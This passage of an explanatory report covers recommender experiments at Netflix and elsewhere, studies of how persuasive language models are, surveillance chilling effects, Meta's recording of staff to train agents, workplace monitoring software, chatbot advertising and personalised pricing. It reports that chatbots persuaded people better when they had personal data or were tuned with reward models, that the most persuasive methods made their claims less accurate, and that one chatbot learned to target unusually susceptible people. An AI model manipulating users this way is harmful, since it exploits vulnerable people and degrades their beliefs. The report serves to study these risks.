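| Most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| An older method of personalisation | −4% | +37.5% |

Engagement here means the chance that someone watches anything on a given day. Like the Spotify experiment, the concentration figures suggest that good personalisation spreads viewing across more titles than a popularity list does. But the older method was also personalised, and it concentrated viewing almost as much as the popularity list, so the effect depends on the system's design, as it did in the simulations.

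These losses are simulated, but Netflix also ran a randomised test to check the model. Over five weeks, it slightly changed the recommendations for eight groups of about a million subscribers each, showing each group more of one kind of title, such as films or unscripted shows, and less of everything else. The correlation between the model's predictions and how viewers actually switched between titles was 0.86. This is good evidence that the model can predict the effect of modest changes, but replacing every recommendation with a random one is a far larger change than any the test included.

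The researchers also examined why people are more likely than the average viewer to watch the titles Netflix recommends to them. They attribute 51% of the difference to selection (these people already liked such titles), 7% to exposure (a recommendation makes anyone more likely to watch) and 42% to targeting (a recommendation has a larger effect on the people Netflix chooses).

The 42% is less impressive than it sounds, because the model assumes that recommending a given title in a given position multiplies everyone's odds of watching it by the same factor. Suppose that factor is 2:

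| | Average subscriber | Subscriber Netflix would choose |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of watching without a recommendation | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of watching with one | 2% | 9.5% |

The gap between 9.5% and 1% is 8.5 percentage points, of which 4 come from selection, 1 from exposure and 3.5 from targeting. Targeting accounts for about 41% of the gap, even though nobody in this example is unusually responsive to recommendations, because doubling a larger number produces a larger increase.

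Five of the six researchers worked for Netflix and had a financial stake in it, and the sixth had been a paid contractor. They decline to make precise claims about whether viewers are better off. Still, the study is consistent with what happened at TipTop, where people given random posts used the app much less. Some of that lost time may have been compulsive use, but probably not all of it.

### Reading motives from a screen

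Recommenders mostly predict what someone will do next. Language models have made it easier to build richer profiles that explain why they do it. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers people's motives from records such as chat logs or screenshots of their computer use.

The system first uses a language model to write down plain observations, for example that someone switched between three note-taking apps, spent an hour setting up keyboard shortcuts and abandoned a half-written outline. The model then groups observations that form a pattern or seem to conflict, and proposes a motive, perhaps that this person enjoys setting up productivity tools more than using them. It repeats the process on its own conclusions to connect behaviour across days and applications. The same observation can support several conclusions.

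In an evaluation with 174 ratings, the system's conclusions scored 1.17 for depth on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −0.37 for an earlier method. They scored 1.30 for accuracy, somewhat below the earlier method's 1.72. That trade-off is reasonable for a helpful assistant, which can ask if it has misunderstood, but more worrying if an employer or a police force acts on the conclusion without asking.

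The researchers also had the system observe 12 people's computers for at least four days and propose tasks it could do for them. Proposals based on inferred motives met people's underlying needs better than proposals made without them. The experiment shows that a few days of ordinary computer use can reveal something useful about people's motives, but it did not test whether anyone could use that knowledge to change a person's mind.

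### Does a profile help a persuader?

Fears about personalised persuasion go back to the era of Facebook "likes". According to *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, researchers have estimated that a model with 300 of someone's likes can judge their personality better than their spouse can. In 2017, Matz and colleagues reported field experiments in which adverts matched to users' personalities worked better than mismatched ones. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* notes that the experiments involved more than 3.5 million people and focused on extraversion and openness to experience.

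Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook had not assigned people to the adverts at random. Its delivery system selects users who are likely to respond to each advert, so the matched and mismatched versions could have reached different kinds of people, a problem that even a huge sample doesn't fix. The dispute is now mostly of historical interest, since a chatbot can write a different argument for each person and researchers can control who sees it.

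Early tests of whether personalisation makes AI-written messages more persuasive gave mixed results. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than unmatched ones, across studies with 1,788 participants in total. In a 2023 experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, cited in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4's political messages were persuasive, but no more so when the model tailored them to the reader.

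Salvi's team then tested persuasion in live debates. Participants argued for or against a proposition, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation, with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received data on the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

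*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), the final version of the paper, reports an experiment with 900 participants. When GPT-4 had participants' personal details, its odds of increasing their agreement were 81.2% higher than a human opponent's. The paper also expresses this result as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive, since odds of 1.812 to 1 are a 64.4% chance. The 64.4% figure is easier to understand and sounds less dramatic.

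That comparison changes two things, because the opponent is an AI and also has personal details. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the details isolates their effect. The paper originally reported a significant difference between the two, but *Author Correction* fixed a calculation error in September 2026. The corrected estimate is that the details raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The experiment was too small to show whether the details helped a lot or not at all.

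In three experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Most of the models tried to move them towards a chosen position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average. When the prompt only told the models to be as persuasive as they could, they shifted ratings by 8.34 points relative to a control group.

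| Change to the model or its instructions | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |

Personal information increased the effect of the simple prompt by only about 5%. The researchers tried three ways of using it, including training models on it, and none added more than one point. The gain may be small because people explain their views during a conversation, so even a model that starts with no information about them can tailor its replies.

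The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because the interval in Salvi's experiment is wide enough to include a small benefit like the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. The larger experiment is better evidence that the average benefit of a basic profile is small, but it can't rule out a larger benefit with a few unusually susceptible people, the kind Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to single out.

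The reward model in the table also used data about people. The team trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one. With open models, using records of how thousands of other people had responded increased persuasion about five times as much as using facts about the person in the conversation. A law that restricts only individual profiling would therefore not cover the more effective use of such data.

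The most persuasive methods worked by adding more factual claims, and they also made the claims less accurate. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the shift in people's views produced by GPT-4o remained.

None of these chatbots had a profile like the ones Zhao and colleagues built. Their personal information came from surveys and consisted of demographic details, political views and the reasons people gave for those views. They had no data on what participants did late at night, what they bought when they were sad or which messages they started and deleted. Whether such data would make a chatbot more persuasive remains untested. If it would, there is some evidence that disclosure alone wouldn't remove the advantage. The study of microtargeting warnings found that people remained easier to persuade with matched messages even after a warning.

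### Slow effects and shared feeds

Most of these experiments lasted between a week and a month, which is long enough to detect changes in what people click on but perhaps too short to detect changes in their attitudes. Milli and colleagues point to experiments on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues (2023), who measured political hostility between two weeks and three months after changing people's feeds and found no significant effect. A change that builds up over years could still be too small to detect in that time.

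Platforms also tend to end the comparison early. The differences in the Spotify experiment shrank quickly once it was over, which suggests that two weeks of recommendations did not change listeners' tastes. But Spotify first removed the podcast shelf and then, about a month after the test, gave everyone the personalised version, which left no group without it for comparison.

Population-wide effects are even harder to measure, because both groups in an experiment share the same platform. Suppose engagement ranking rewards angry posts, and creators respond by increasing them from 5% to 10% of what they publish. The ranking then favours the angriest posts, so 15% of a normal feed is angry. A researcher who gives 1% of users a random feed will find 10% angry posts there and conclude that the ranking adds 5 percentage points. The true effect is 10 points, because only 5% of posts would be angry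 if nobody had ranked by engagement. The experiment misses half of the effect because users with random feeds still see posts that creators wrote for the ranking.

The TipTop experiment affected only a small share of users. Kalra treats this as an advantage because creators had no reason to change what they made, so the experiment could isolate how users responded. For the same reason, it can't show what would happen if a government banned personalised feeds altogether. The chronological feeds in the Twitter study have a similar flaw, because people often follow accounts that the ranking first showed them.

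Researchers could get around this by randomising whole communities. In the Music Lab experiment of 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts divided listeners into separate online worlds, each with its own download counts, and different songs became hits in different worlds. A similar test of feeds would need many regions with few links between them, and a platform willing to run different systems in each for years.

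### Who decides what to test

Only the platform can change its feed for millions of people, so it has a lot of influence over which questions researchers can answer. A random feed reduced the time people spent on TipTop by more than a third, and few companies would volunteer for that. Kalra also notes that platforms are reluctant to remove harmful posts in experiments because they fear accusations of political bias, so Kalra had to simulate such policies instead.

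Companies also limit what outsiders can check. The platform behind the sleep campaign did not tell Luo and colleagues how many points it had added to the clips' scores, and their results appeared four years after the campaign. Because TipTop is anonymous, nobody else can examine the app or repeat the test. The Spotify paper leaves out some sample sizes for confidentiality. The published findings may still be right, and several embarrass the platforms, but it is hard to know which unflattering results were never published.

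Access can also raise ethical problems. TipTop's users had consented to the experiment only through the app's terms of service. Those who had previously seen the fewest toxic posts saw about three more a month because of the experiment.

Milli and colleagues recruited users and collected tweets through their browsers, so they did not need Twitter's cooperation. They were free to ask users whether they valued what they saw. Because they worked outside Twitter, they could compare two feeds but could not give anyone a new one and see how that person's life changed.

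## How people behave when they know they are recorded

The feed experiments changed what people saw without changing who they thought was watching. Believing that someone is watching can be enough to stop people from doing things they otherwise would, which is known as a chilling effect. For example, someone who finds a lump may avoid looking up the symptoms because an insurer might one day see the search.

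### More than silence

The legal scholar Penney argues in *Chilling Effects* (2025) that people under threat say less, and also do and say what they believe others expect. An employee who suspects that managers read the staff chat may delete a complaint about the new rota, but may also post that the rota looks great. Penney considers the usual legal account of chilling effects too narrow because it covers only the silence that results when a vague law leaves people unsure what they may say.

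The book's introduction, *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, names four factors that strengthen the effect:

- Observation: someone is watching, or people think so.
- Uncertainty: people don't know exactly what the law or their community allows.
- Personalisation: the threat singles out a particular person.
- Power and authority: the watcher can punish.

Penney expects these threats to compound. One example in the introduction is Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist in New York. In August 2020, dozens of police officers surrounded his flat, carrying a facial-recognition report that included a photograph from his Instagram account. The charges against him later failed, but Ingram toned down his campaigning and declined what he called a "dream job".

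Penney argues that people conform because it is safer, since those who act like everyone else attract less attention and keep their allies. Conformity can also produce extreme speech if the group around someone is extreme. That makes the theory harder to test, because silence, polite agreement and furious denunciation can all count as conformity. For a fair test, researchers would have to specify in advance which group's expectations people will follow.

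Experiments show that observation can bring behaviour closer to social norms. Seymour, McNicoll and Koenig-Robert (2024), in *Big brother*, review studies in which people who thought someone was watching gave more to others and were less likely to steal, cheat or drop litter. Such conformity is often welcome. Their own experiment, with 54 students, found an involuntary reaction. Students who knew that a camera was on them noticed faces hidden by a flickering pattern almost a second sooner than students left alone, though they were no quicker to notice simple stripes. This reaction isn't evidence of obedience, but the watched students said they didn't think the cameras had affected their performance, which suggests that people can misjudge how observation affects them.

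A chilling effect also differs from the "spiral of silence", a theory that Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed in 1974. In that theory, people who think they hold a minority opinion keep quiet because they fear social isolation. With a chilling effect, people hold back because they sense that a company or government is recording them. The difference is clearest for private acts such as web searches. Friends don't normally see these, so fear of isolation can't easily explain a fall in sensitive searches.

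Surveys suggest that fear of surveillance and fear of being in the minority both discourage people from speaking. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of 484 Turkish users of X. Those who perceived more government surveillance were less willing to express opinions, whether or not they thought the majority agreed with them. In a 2014 survey of 1,801 Americans, by contrast, people who thought they were in the minority were less willing to discuss a sensitive topic in any setting. These findings are correlations, so they don't establish which fear made people less willing to speak.

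### Wikipedia after Snowden

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described secret programmes for collecting internet data on a huge scale, including PRISM, which collected data from companies such as Google and Facebook. Researchers could then check whether people had changed what they looked up online after the news broke.

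In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) examined 81 million page views over 32 months for 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Penney chose the articles using a list of terrorism-related keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor the media.

Because the news reached almost everyone, Penney had no unaffected group of readers for comparison. The study instead used an interrupted time series, which compares what happened after an event with what the earlier trend would have predicted:

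views in month t = a + b × t + c × after + d × (months since the event) + error

Here, a is the starting level and b is the monthly trend before June 2013. "After" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 from then on, so c measures any sudden jump or fall and d any change in the trend.

This method is weak because other events can also interrupt a series. The article on Hamas normally averaged about 72,000 views a month but reached 929,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, during conflicts in Gaza. With that article included, total views fell by more than 30% in June 2013 and the trend did not change significantly. Without it, total views fell by about 24%, and a rise of 41,000 views a month became a decline of 26,000. Penney had good reason to leave the article out, but the evidence for a lasting effect depends on leaving it out. The disclosures also came two months after the Boston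 Marathon bombing, which may have temporarily raised interest in terrorism and made the later fall look larger.

Total traffic to English Wikipedia fell by 15% in the same month, so Penney added comparison groups that were less likely to worry readers.

| Articles | Immediate change in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| The 30 terrorism articles used for the final comparison, chosen for high privacy ratings | −26% |
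| Domestic security agencies | −19% |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and ports | −2% |

Penney emphasises that the fall for security agencies wasn't statistically significant, while the fall for terrorism was. But the two falls, 19% and 26%, are fairly close, and they don't necessarily differ just because only one is significant. The gap was wider in another version of the analysis, which corrects for the tendency of each month's figure to resemble the last, with the terrorism articles falling by 25% and the security articles by 7%.

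Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Penney takes this as a sign that people would avoid these subjects, but it is slightly below the midpoint of 3. Together, the results are reasonable evidence that some readers stayed away, but the size and duration of the effect are uncertain. Page views also can't show whether those readers found the same information elsewhere.

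### Searches, privacy tools and surveys

Google searches provide a second natural experiment. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared searches for sensitive, embarrassing and neutral terms before and after the disclosures. Tucker said in Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, that there were many reasons to expect no effect. An early version of the study found that privacy-sensitive searches fell by about 5%. The 2017 version covered 41 countries and found that searches fell significantly for both personally sensitive terms and terms that might interest a government.

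The neutral terms and the number of countries make a single local event less likely to have distorted this study's results than Penney's. The data still don't show what individuals did, and some people may have moved their searches elsewhere instead of giving them up. Another study, summarised by Festic and colleagues, found that traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises privacy, increased from June 2013.

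*The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, a 2017 review by Marthews and Tucker, discusses a common reason for doubting that mass surveillance changes people's behaviour. A driver may panic at the sight of a police car but hardly think about a mass surveillance programme, because the car suggests that the police are interested in that driver. This corresponds to Penney's personalisation factor, which was weak for most people in 2013. The review nevertheless concludes that mass surveillance had a meaningful chilling effect.

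*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* reports modest changes in how American internet users behaved after Edward Snowden's leaks about government surveillance. In the week after the first news stories, the share of Bing users searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points. Visits to privacy-related pages rose by 4%, then fell below their earlier level. The number of people using Tor, which hides what someone does online, rose by up to 10%, but only in the third to fifth weeks. For comparison, the share of users searching for the new British royal baby rose by 1.5 percentage points on the day of his birth.

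These figures suggest that few people became much more interested in privacy. They are consistent with the studies of Wikipedia and Google, because people can avoid a subject without looking up the word "privacy". Skipping an article about explosives also takes no effort, whereas installing Tor takes time and some technical confidence.

Surveys produce larger numbers, but they rely on people to report their own behaviour. In a report by Pew Research Center (2015), 25% of Americans who had heard of the programmes said they had changed how they used technology at least somewhat, and 17% said they had changed how they used search engines. Penney's *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (Slate, 2017) describes another survey, in which many people said government surveillance would make them less likely to discuss certain things online. They responded similarly to the idea of a law against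 certain kinds of online speech. The answers in this second survey concerned imagined situations, and people often predict their own behaviour poorly.

People may also hide changes in their behaviour from researchers. According to Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real*, 70.7% of Muslim Americans in a 2007 survey thought the government was monitoring Muslims' internet use, but 89.1% said they had changed nothing. They may have been telling the truth, but people who think the government is watching also have a reason not to tell a stranger that they have started hiding things.

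### Nineteen prompts in six weeks

Festic and colleagues avoided the problem of coinciding events by randomising what people read. They recruited internet users in German-speaking Switzerland and told them the study was about online news. Over six weeks in autumn 2023, participants received 19 prompts, each with a notification and a short news article on a sensitive subject. The analysis included the 827 people who completed at least 12 prompts.

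Each time, participants had a 70% chance of getting a version that mentioned data collection. For example, the ordinary article on abortion covered new bans in American states, while the other version described women deleting period-tracking apps because they feared someone could use the data against them. Everyone saw both kinds of article over the six weeks, so the researchers could compare each person with themselves.

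| Behaviour | What the researchers recorded | Effect of reading about data collection |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing an opinion online | Comfort, from 1 to 5 | Fell by 0.17 points |
| Searching for information | Whether participants felt comfortable searching and pasted in a link | Odds multiplied by 0.87 |
| Disclosing personal information | Whether they answered a question, such as whether they had had a Covid vaccine | Odds multiplied by 0.77 |

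Odds ratios can make effects sound larger than they are. Suppose 80 out of 100 people would search after reading the ordinary article, or odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.87 gives 3.48 to 1, or about 78 people. If 80 would disclose something personal, multiplying the odds by 0.77 leaves about 75. These are small changes from a single article, but people see many such reminders in a year.

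The opinion result is the weakest evidence of real behaviour, because participants only rated how comfortable they would feel and didn't have to post anything. The other two measures are closer to real behaviour, because people had to find and paste a link or decide whether to give researchers a personal fact. Even so, telling a university something is different from telling an app, and many participants said they trusted the university.

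The cause is also harder to identify because the articles about data collection raised participants' sense of being watched by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, yet lowered their comfort with sharing opinions by four times as much. Most people may already have felt watched, and the articles may have reminded them of it without changing that belief. The articles may also have been more worrying for other reasons. A story about women deleting health apps, for example, might make someone reluctant to discuss abortion because it makes the subject seem more dangerous. The researchers also excluded two subjects, household electricity use and the grooming of children online, because those articles did not increase the sense of being watched.

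The researchers then compared people who had, by chance, received more articles about data collection with people who had received fewer. Those who received more were less comfortable searching, but the differences for sharing opinions and disclosing information weren't statistically significant. This was a weak test of whether the effect builds up, because everyone had the same 70% chance of receiving such an article each time, so most people received a similar number, typically around 13. Comfort with sharing opinions was an estimated 0.42 points lower for someone who always saw such an article than for someone who never did, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

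Participants showed little sign of growing more cautious about sharing opinions. Their comfort with doing so rose by about 0.23 points over the six weeks, which was larger than the drop caused by a single article. They may have become used to the study, but their comfort with disclosing personal information fell over the same period.

Afterwards, the researchers held group discussions with 33 participants, all of whom said they held back online. Some thought they did so more in daily life than in the study, and Festic and colleagues conclude that the experiment probably underestimated the effect. That is plausible, because the experiment measured only how an extra reminder affected people who already lived with constant data collection. But the researchers had shown participants their own results, which may have encouraged them to describe themselves as cautious. An earlier survey of 1,202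 Swiss internet users illustrates the gap between self-reports and experiments, as between 20% and 45% reported chilling effects, depending on the activity.

### When people push back

Knowing that a system is judging them does not always make people conform. Schlund and Zitek (2024) found this in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, using four experiments that compared monitoring by an algorithm with monitoring by a person.

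In the first experiment, 107 people recalled being under each kind of surveillance. When the monitoring was algorithmic, they remembered having less freedom and a stronger wish to criticise, avoid or "game" it. The next two experiments asked students to invent theme-park attractions over Zoom while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" appeared to watch. The AI was actually an account the researchers had created. Partway through, it or the assistant told the students they weren't producing enough ideas.

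| | AI watching | Person watching |
|---|---|---|
| Students who criticised the monitoring, first Zoom experiment | 30.9% | 6.6% |
| Ideas per student, first Zoom experiment | 6.1 | 8.4 |
| Students who criticised the monitoring, second Zoom experiment | 11.7% | 0% |
| Ideas per student, second Zoom experiment | 6.2 | 7.7 |

The second Zoom experiment is more reliable, because it removed differences in how long the watcher was present and how the message arrived. Schlund and Zitek treat both the complaints and the lower output as resistance. The complaints clearly are resistance, but students might have produced fewer ideas because they felt nervous or discouraged. Loss of freedom helped explain the complaints statistically, but not the fall in ideas.

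In the final experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre where either an algorithm or a person assessed their calls. When the purpose was to evaluate them, they felt less free if the algorithm did it. They were also slightly more inclined to quit, but chance could explain that difference. When the purpose was to give them feedback, neither difference remained. People seem to object more to how an employer uses an algorithm's assessment than to the algorithm itself.

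None of the four experiments included an unmonitored group, so they show that people resist monitoring by algorithms more than monitoring by human supervisors, but not that monitoring makes people less compliant overall. The possible penalty probably affects behaviour too. Students risk nothing by complaining about a Zoom study. In a real exam, software that flags unusual movements can lead to an accusation of cheating, and one student whom Schlund and Zitek quote tries to sit "like a mannequin". People can also resist and conform at the same time, for example by following a rule carefully while looking for another job.

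A study that Festic and colleagues summarise surveyed 504 Hong Kong residents before and after a national security law took effect, and found no direct chilling effect on political expression on Facebook. Opponents of the government were more afraid of the law. That fear was associated with more careful privacy management, which was in turn associated with greater political engagement. They may have continued to speak while restricting who could see what they said. The result is surprising given the law's severe penalties, though it relies on what people were willing to disclose in a survey.

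Learning about data collection doesn't necessarily chill people's behaviour either. In an experiment with 500 mostly female Austrian students, teaching them about it had no significant effect on their behaviour, and those who learned facts about data collection reported less chilling over time. This may fit with the Swiss results if a lesson makes data collection seem manageable and a news story makes it seem threatening. The experiment also suggests that companies can explain their practices to people without making them censor themselves.

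### Guarded behaviour as training data

Self-censorship becomes a problem for AI when developers treat records of cautious behaviour as evidence of what people normally want. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people would ordinarily read about their legal rights at protests, but news of monitoring deters 60 of them. The log now shows 40 readers, and a model trained on it learns that 4% of people read such pages instead of the usual 10%.

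A recommender might respond by showing those pages to fewer people, which would reduce the number of readers further. A security system could do more harm. If it flags anything that fewer than 5% of people do, it will now flag the 40 remaining readers, although their behaviour hasn't changed. They are false positives, flagged only because other readers stopped out of fear. If news of the flags spreads, more readers may stop, and the next version of the model will rate the rest as even more unusual.

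Penney distinguishes silence from conformity. When people stay silent, developers might be able to use older data or data from people who feel safer to estimate what is missing, but conformity adds false evidence. The employee who praised the rota produced a positive comment that looks just like a sincere one, and a system that rewards positive comments would learn that staff like the rota. An employer that records its own staff to train software has a similar problem, because it captures how they work when they know they are being recorded. A government that punishes dissent also has this kind of problem when it tries to learn what its citizens think.

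Some groups may hold back more than others. In the Swiss experiment, women's comfort with sharing opinions was 0.36 points lower than men's, a gap about twice the size of the effect of reading about data collection. Older and less educated people were also less comfortable. The articles did not affect any of these groups significantly more than others, so the differences probably existed before participants read them. A model trained on what people post would still learn less about the views of those who post less.

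There is separate evidence for each half of this argument. The Swiss experiment shows that reminders of data collection can make people slightly more guarded, and simulations show how a recommender can mistake constrained behaviour for preference. But neither Penney, nor Marthews and Tucker, nor Festic and colleagues trained models on the behaviour they studied, so their results can't show how much that behaviour would distort a model. With effects as small as those in Switzerland, a model of common behaviour might barely change, but one built to detect rare behaviour could change a lot.

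The Swiss design could help measure how much of people's caution a model learns as normal behaviour. Researchers could train one model on what people did after reading ordinary articles and another on what the same people did after reading articles about data collection, then compare the models' predictions.

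## What company and regulatory records show

In April 2026, Meta began recording how its US staff used their computers to train AI systems. Internal memos, privacy policies and enforcement files describe this and similar cases. They are good evidence of what companies collect and what they promise to do with it, but there is much less evidence of what happened to the people recorded.

### Meta records its own staff

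Meta called the programme the Model Capability Initiative (MCI). Its software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional snapshots of the screen. Meta wanted the data to train agents, which are AI systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves. According to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the company told staff that its models struggled with things such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. A spokesperson said Meta would use the data only to train models, not to assess anyone's performance.

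The usual way to train an agent on such recordings is imitation. Developers cut a recording into steps and pair what was on the screen with what the person did next. For example, an employee filling in an expense form might press Tab to reach the "country" menu, type F and press Enter to choose France. Training makes the employee's actions more likely:

maximise Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the screen at step t, aₜ is what the employee did, and π is the probability the model gives to that action. Nobody has to rate the employee's work, but the method still involves a value judgement, because it treats whatever the employee did as correct. If staff routinely click past a security warning, the model learns to do the same.

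Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, also wanted agents to learn from employees' corrections. A correction gives developers more information than a plain recording, because it marks the agent's action as worse than the employee's. Bosworth described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while people direct and review them. Meta was about to lay off 10% of its workforce, so some employees had reason to fear they were training their replacements.

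The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* reports that Bosworth told staff they could not opt out on a work laptop. More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the programme. In late May, Reuters reporters Paul and Sterling revealed that MCI was collecting data from more than 200 apps and websites. It also captured emails and direct messages that colleagues abroad sent to US staff, although Meta had said the programme would affect only US employees.

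One employee analysed the software's log files and wrote in a post that it also recorded code changes, the web addresses people visited and anything they copied and pasted. She thought this was enough for "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job". Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to answer questions about her claims. Two employees said her post later disappeared.

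Meta made some concessions on 2 June. Staff could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request exemptions, according to Paul (2026) in *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*. According to heise online's *After protests*, the company also said it would summarise people's activity instead of recording their exact words, and that only a few engineers could see the raw data. Some employees had already found ways to switch the software off.

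Later that month, a Meta engineer warned colleagues that anyone inside the company could open databases of MCI data. Meta then suspended the programme. A spokesperson quoted in WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* said there was "no indication at this time" that employees had accessed the data improperly.

The programme was still suspended in mid-September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). By then the petition had more than 1,800 signatures. Meta said it had not cancelled MCI permanently and that taking part would be optional if the programme resumed. Meta has not said whether it trained any models on the data.

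The collection and the security failure are well documented. No published evidence shows that Meta used the recordings to judge or dismiss anyone. But the exposed data included private conversations, and a promise to use records only for training offers little protection if thousands of colleagues can open them.

### Monitoring software that shares data with outsiders

Smaller employers usually buy monitoring software from another company, so workers' data leave the workplace as soon as the software records them. Researchers at Northeastern University, Vanderbilt University and the University of California, Berkeley, tested nine such products for *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026). They signed up as an employer, logged in as a worker and recorded what each product sent to other companies.

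All nine sent out identifying details such as names and email addresses. The researchers counted 121 separate instances, and the recipients included Facebook, Google, Microsoft and the advertising company AppLovin. They found 104 through web browsers and 39 through mobile apps, so 22 must have occurred through both. Managers' accounts produced 76 of the 121 instances.

The products also sent information about online activity, such as the pages a worker visited and the device they used, to 145 outside web domains. Three of the products could pinpoint a worker's location even when the app was not open on screen. Only two of the nine companies named any of the recipients in their public documents, and both lists were incomplete.

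These figures are easy to exaggerate. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *‘Bossware’ Is Spying on Workers and Sharing Their Data* refers to "hundreds of outside companies", but the study counted 145 domains, some of which belong to the same company, such as google.com and googletagmanager.com. Some recipients also provided ordinary services. Stripe, for example, processes payments, and Intercom runs customer service tools.

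The study did not follow the data any further, so it can't show whether anyone sold them or used them against a worker, but it does show how someone could. Data brokers sell services that match an email address to a person's name, home address and phone number, so a company that receives a work email address and a record of visited pages can add both to an existing profile.

### Conversations as advertising data

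Chatbot conversations contain both what people say about themselves and behavioural data. If someone asks how to waterproof a pair of boots, an advertising system can treat the question as a sign of interest in hiking, much like a click, even if the person never mentions hiking.

Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to personalise their feeds and ads since 16 December 2025. Someone who chats with the AI about hiking, for example, might see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots (Meta, 2025). More than a billion people were using Meta AI each month. The company listed settings for adjusting ads and feeds, but none for excluding AI conversations entirely.

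Meta says it doesn't show people ads based on conversations about subjects such as religion, health, sexual orientation or political views. Its announcement makes no similar promise about recommended posts and videos. According to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, Facebook's revised policy also covers information that other people give the AI about a user.

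OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By August it had launched them in Britain, Brazil, Japan and other countries, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The ads appear below answers for adults on the Free and Go plans. The company matches them to the current conversation, past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads. It excludes sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks.

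ChatGPT users can turn off ad personalisation, but ads will still reflect the current conversation. Those on the free plan can also remove ads in exchange for fewer messages. OpenAI says in *Ads in ChatGPT* that personalised ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. It also says that ads run on separate systems and don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Outsiders can't verify this separation, which matters because the persuasion experiments showed that chatbots can change people's opinions.

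OpenAI's advertising system has already become more elaborate. In February, the company said that if several ads were available, it would first show the one most relevant to the conversation. Its help page now says that advertisers' bids also count. A privacy policy dated 30 April added that OpenAI may receive data from advertisers about what users buy (PPC Land, *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data*, 2026). The company can use these data to measure and improve its ads' performance.

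Purchase data would allow OpenAI to reward sales instead of clicks. Suppose it shows an ad for saucepans to two groups of 1,000 people:

| What people asked about | Clicks | Purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas for a dream kitchen | 50 | 2 |
| Replacing a burnt pan | 20 | 8 |

A system trained on clicks would show a cookware ad to more people who daydream about kitchens, while one trained on purchases would show it to more people who need to replace burnt pans. The second group probably finds the ad more useful. But training on purchases would also direct the ad to people who buy on impulse and regret it later, because the sales data doesn't distinguish them from satisfied buyers.

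Both companies use conversations for advertising, but neither company's documents show that the ads have made users worse off. OpenAI reported in March that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but people can trust a service that exploits them, especially if they don't notice.

### Prices based on personal data

A company can also use behavioural data to decide how much to charge. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, published initial findings from documents supplied by six firms, including Mastercard, McKinsey and the pricing company PROS. The firms sold tools or advice that clients could use to set individual prices or choose which products to show, based on details such as a shopper's location, browsing history, mouse movements and abandoned shopping baskets. They had at least 250 clients, ranging from grocers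 to clothing shops.

FTC staff gave hypothetical examples to protect the firms' confidential information. In one, a shop's system identifies someone as a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers at the top of their search results. The findings show that firms sell tools for personalising prices, but not how many shoppers paid more as a result or by how much.

Personalised prices don't hurt everyone. Suppose a thermometer costs a shop $5. Some shoppers would pay up to $10 for it and others up to $15. The shop can either set the single price that earns it the most or charge each shopper the most they would pay.

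| | Mostly careful shoppers | Mostly free-spending shoppers |
|---|---|---|
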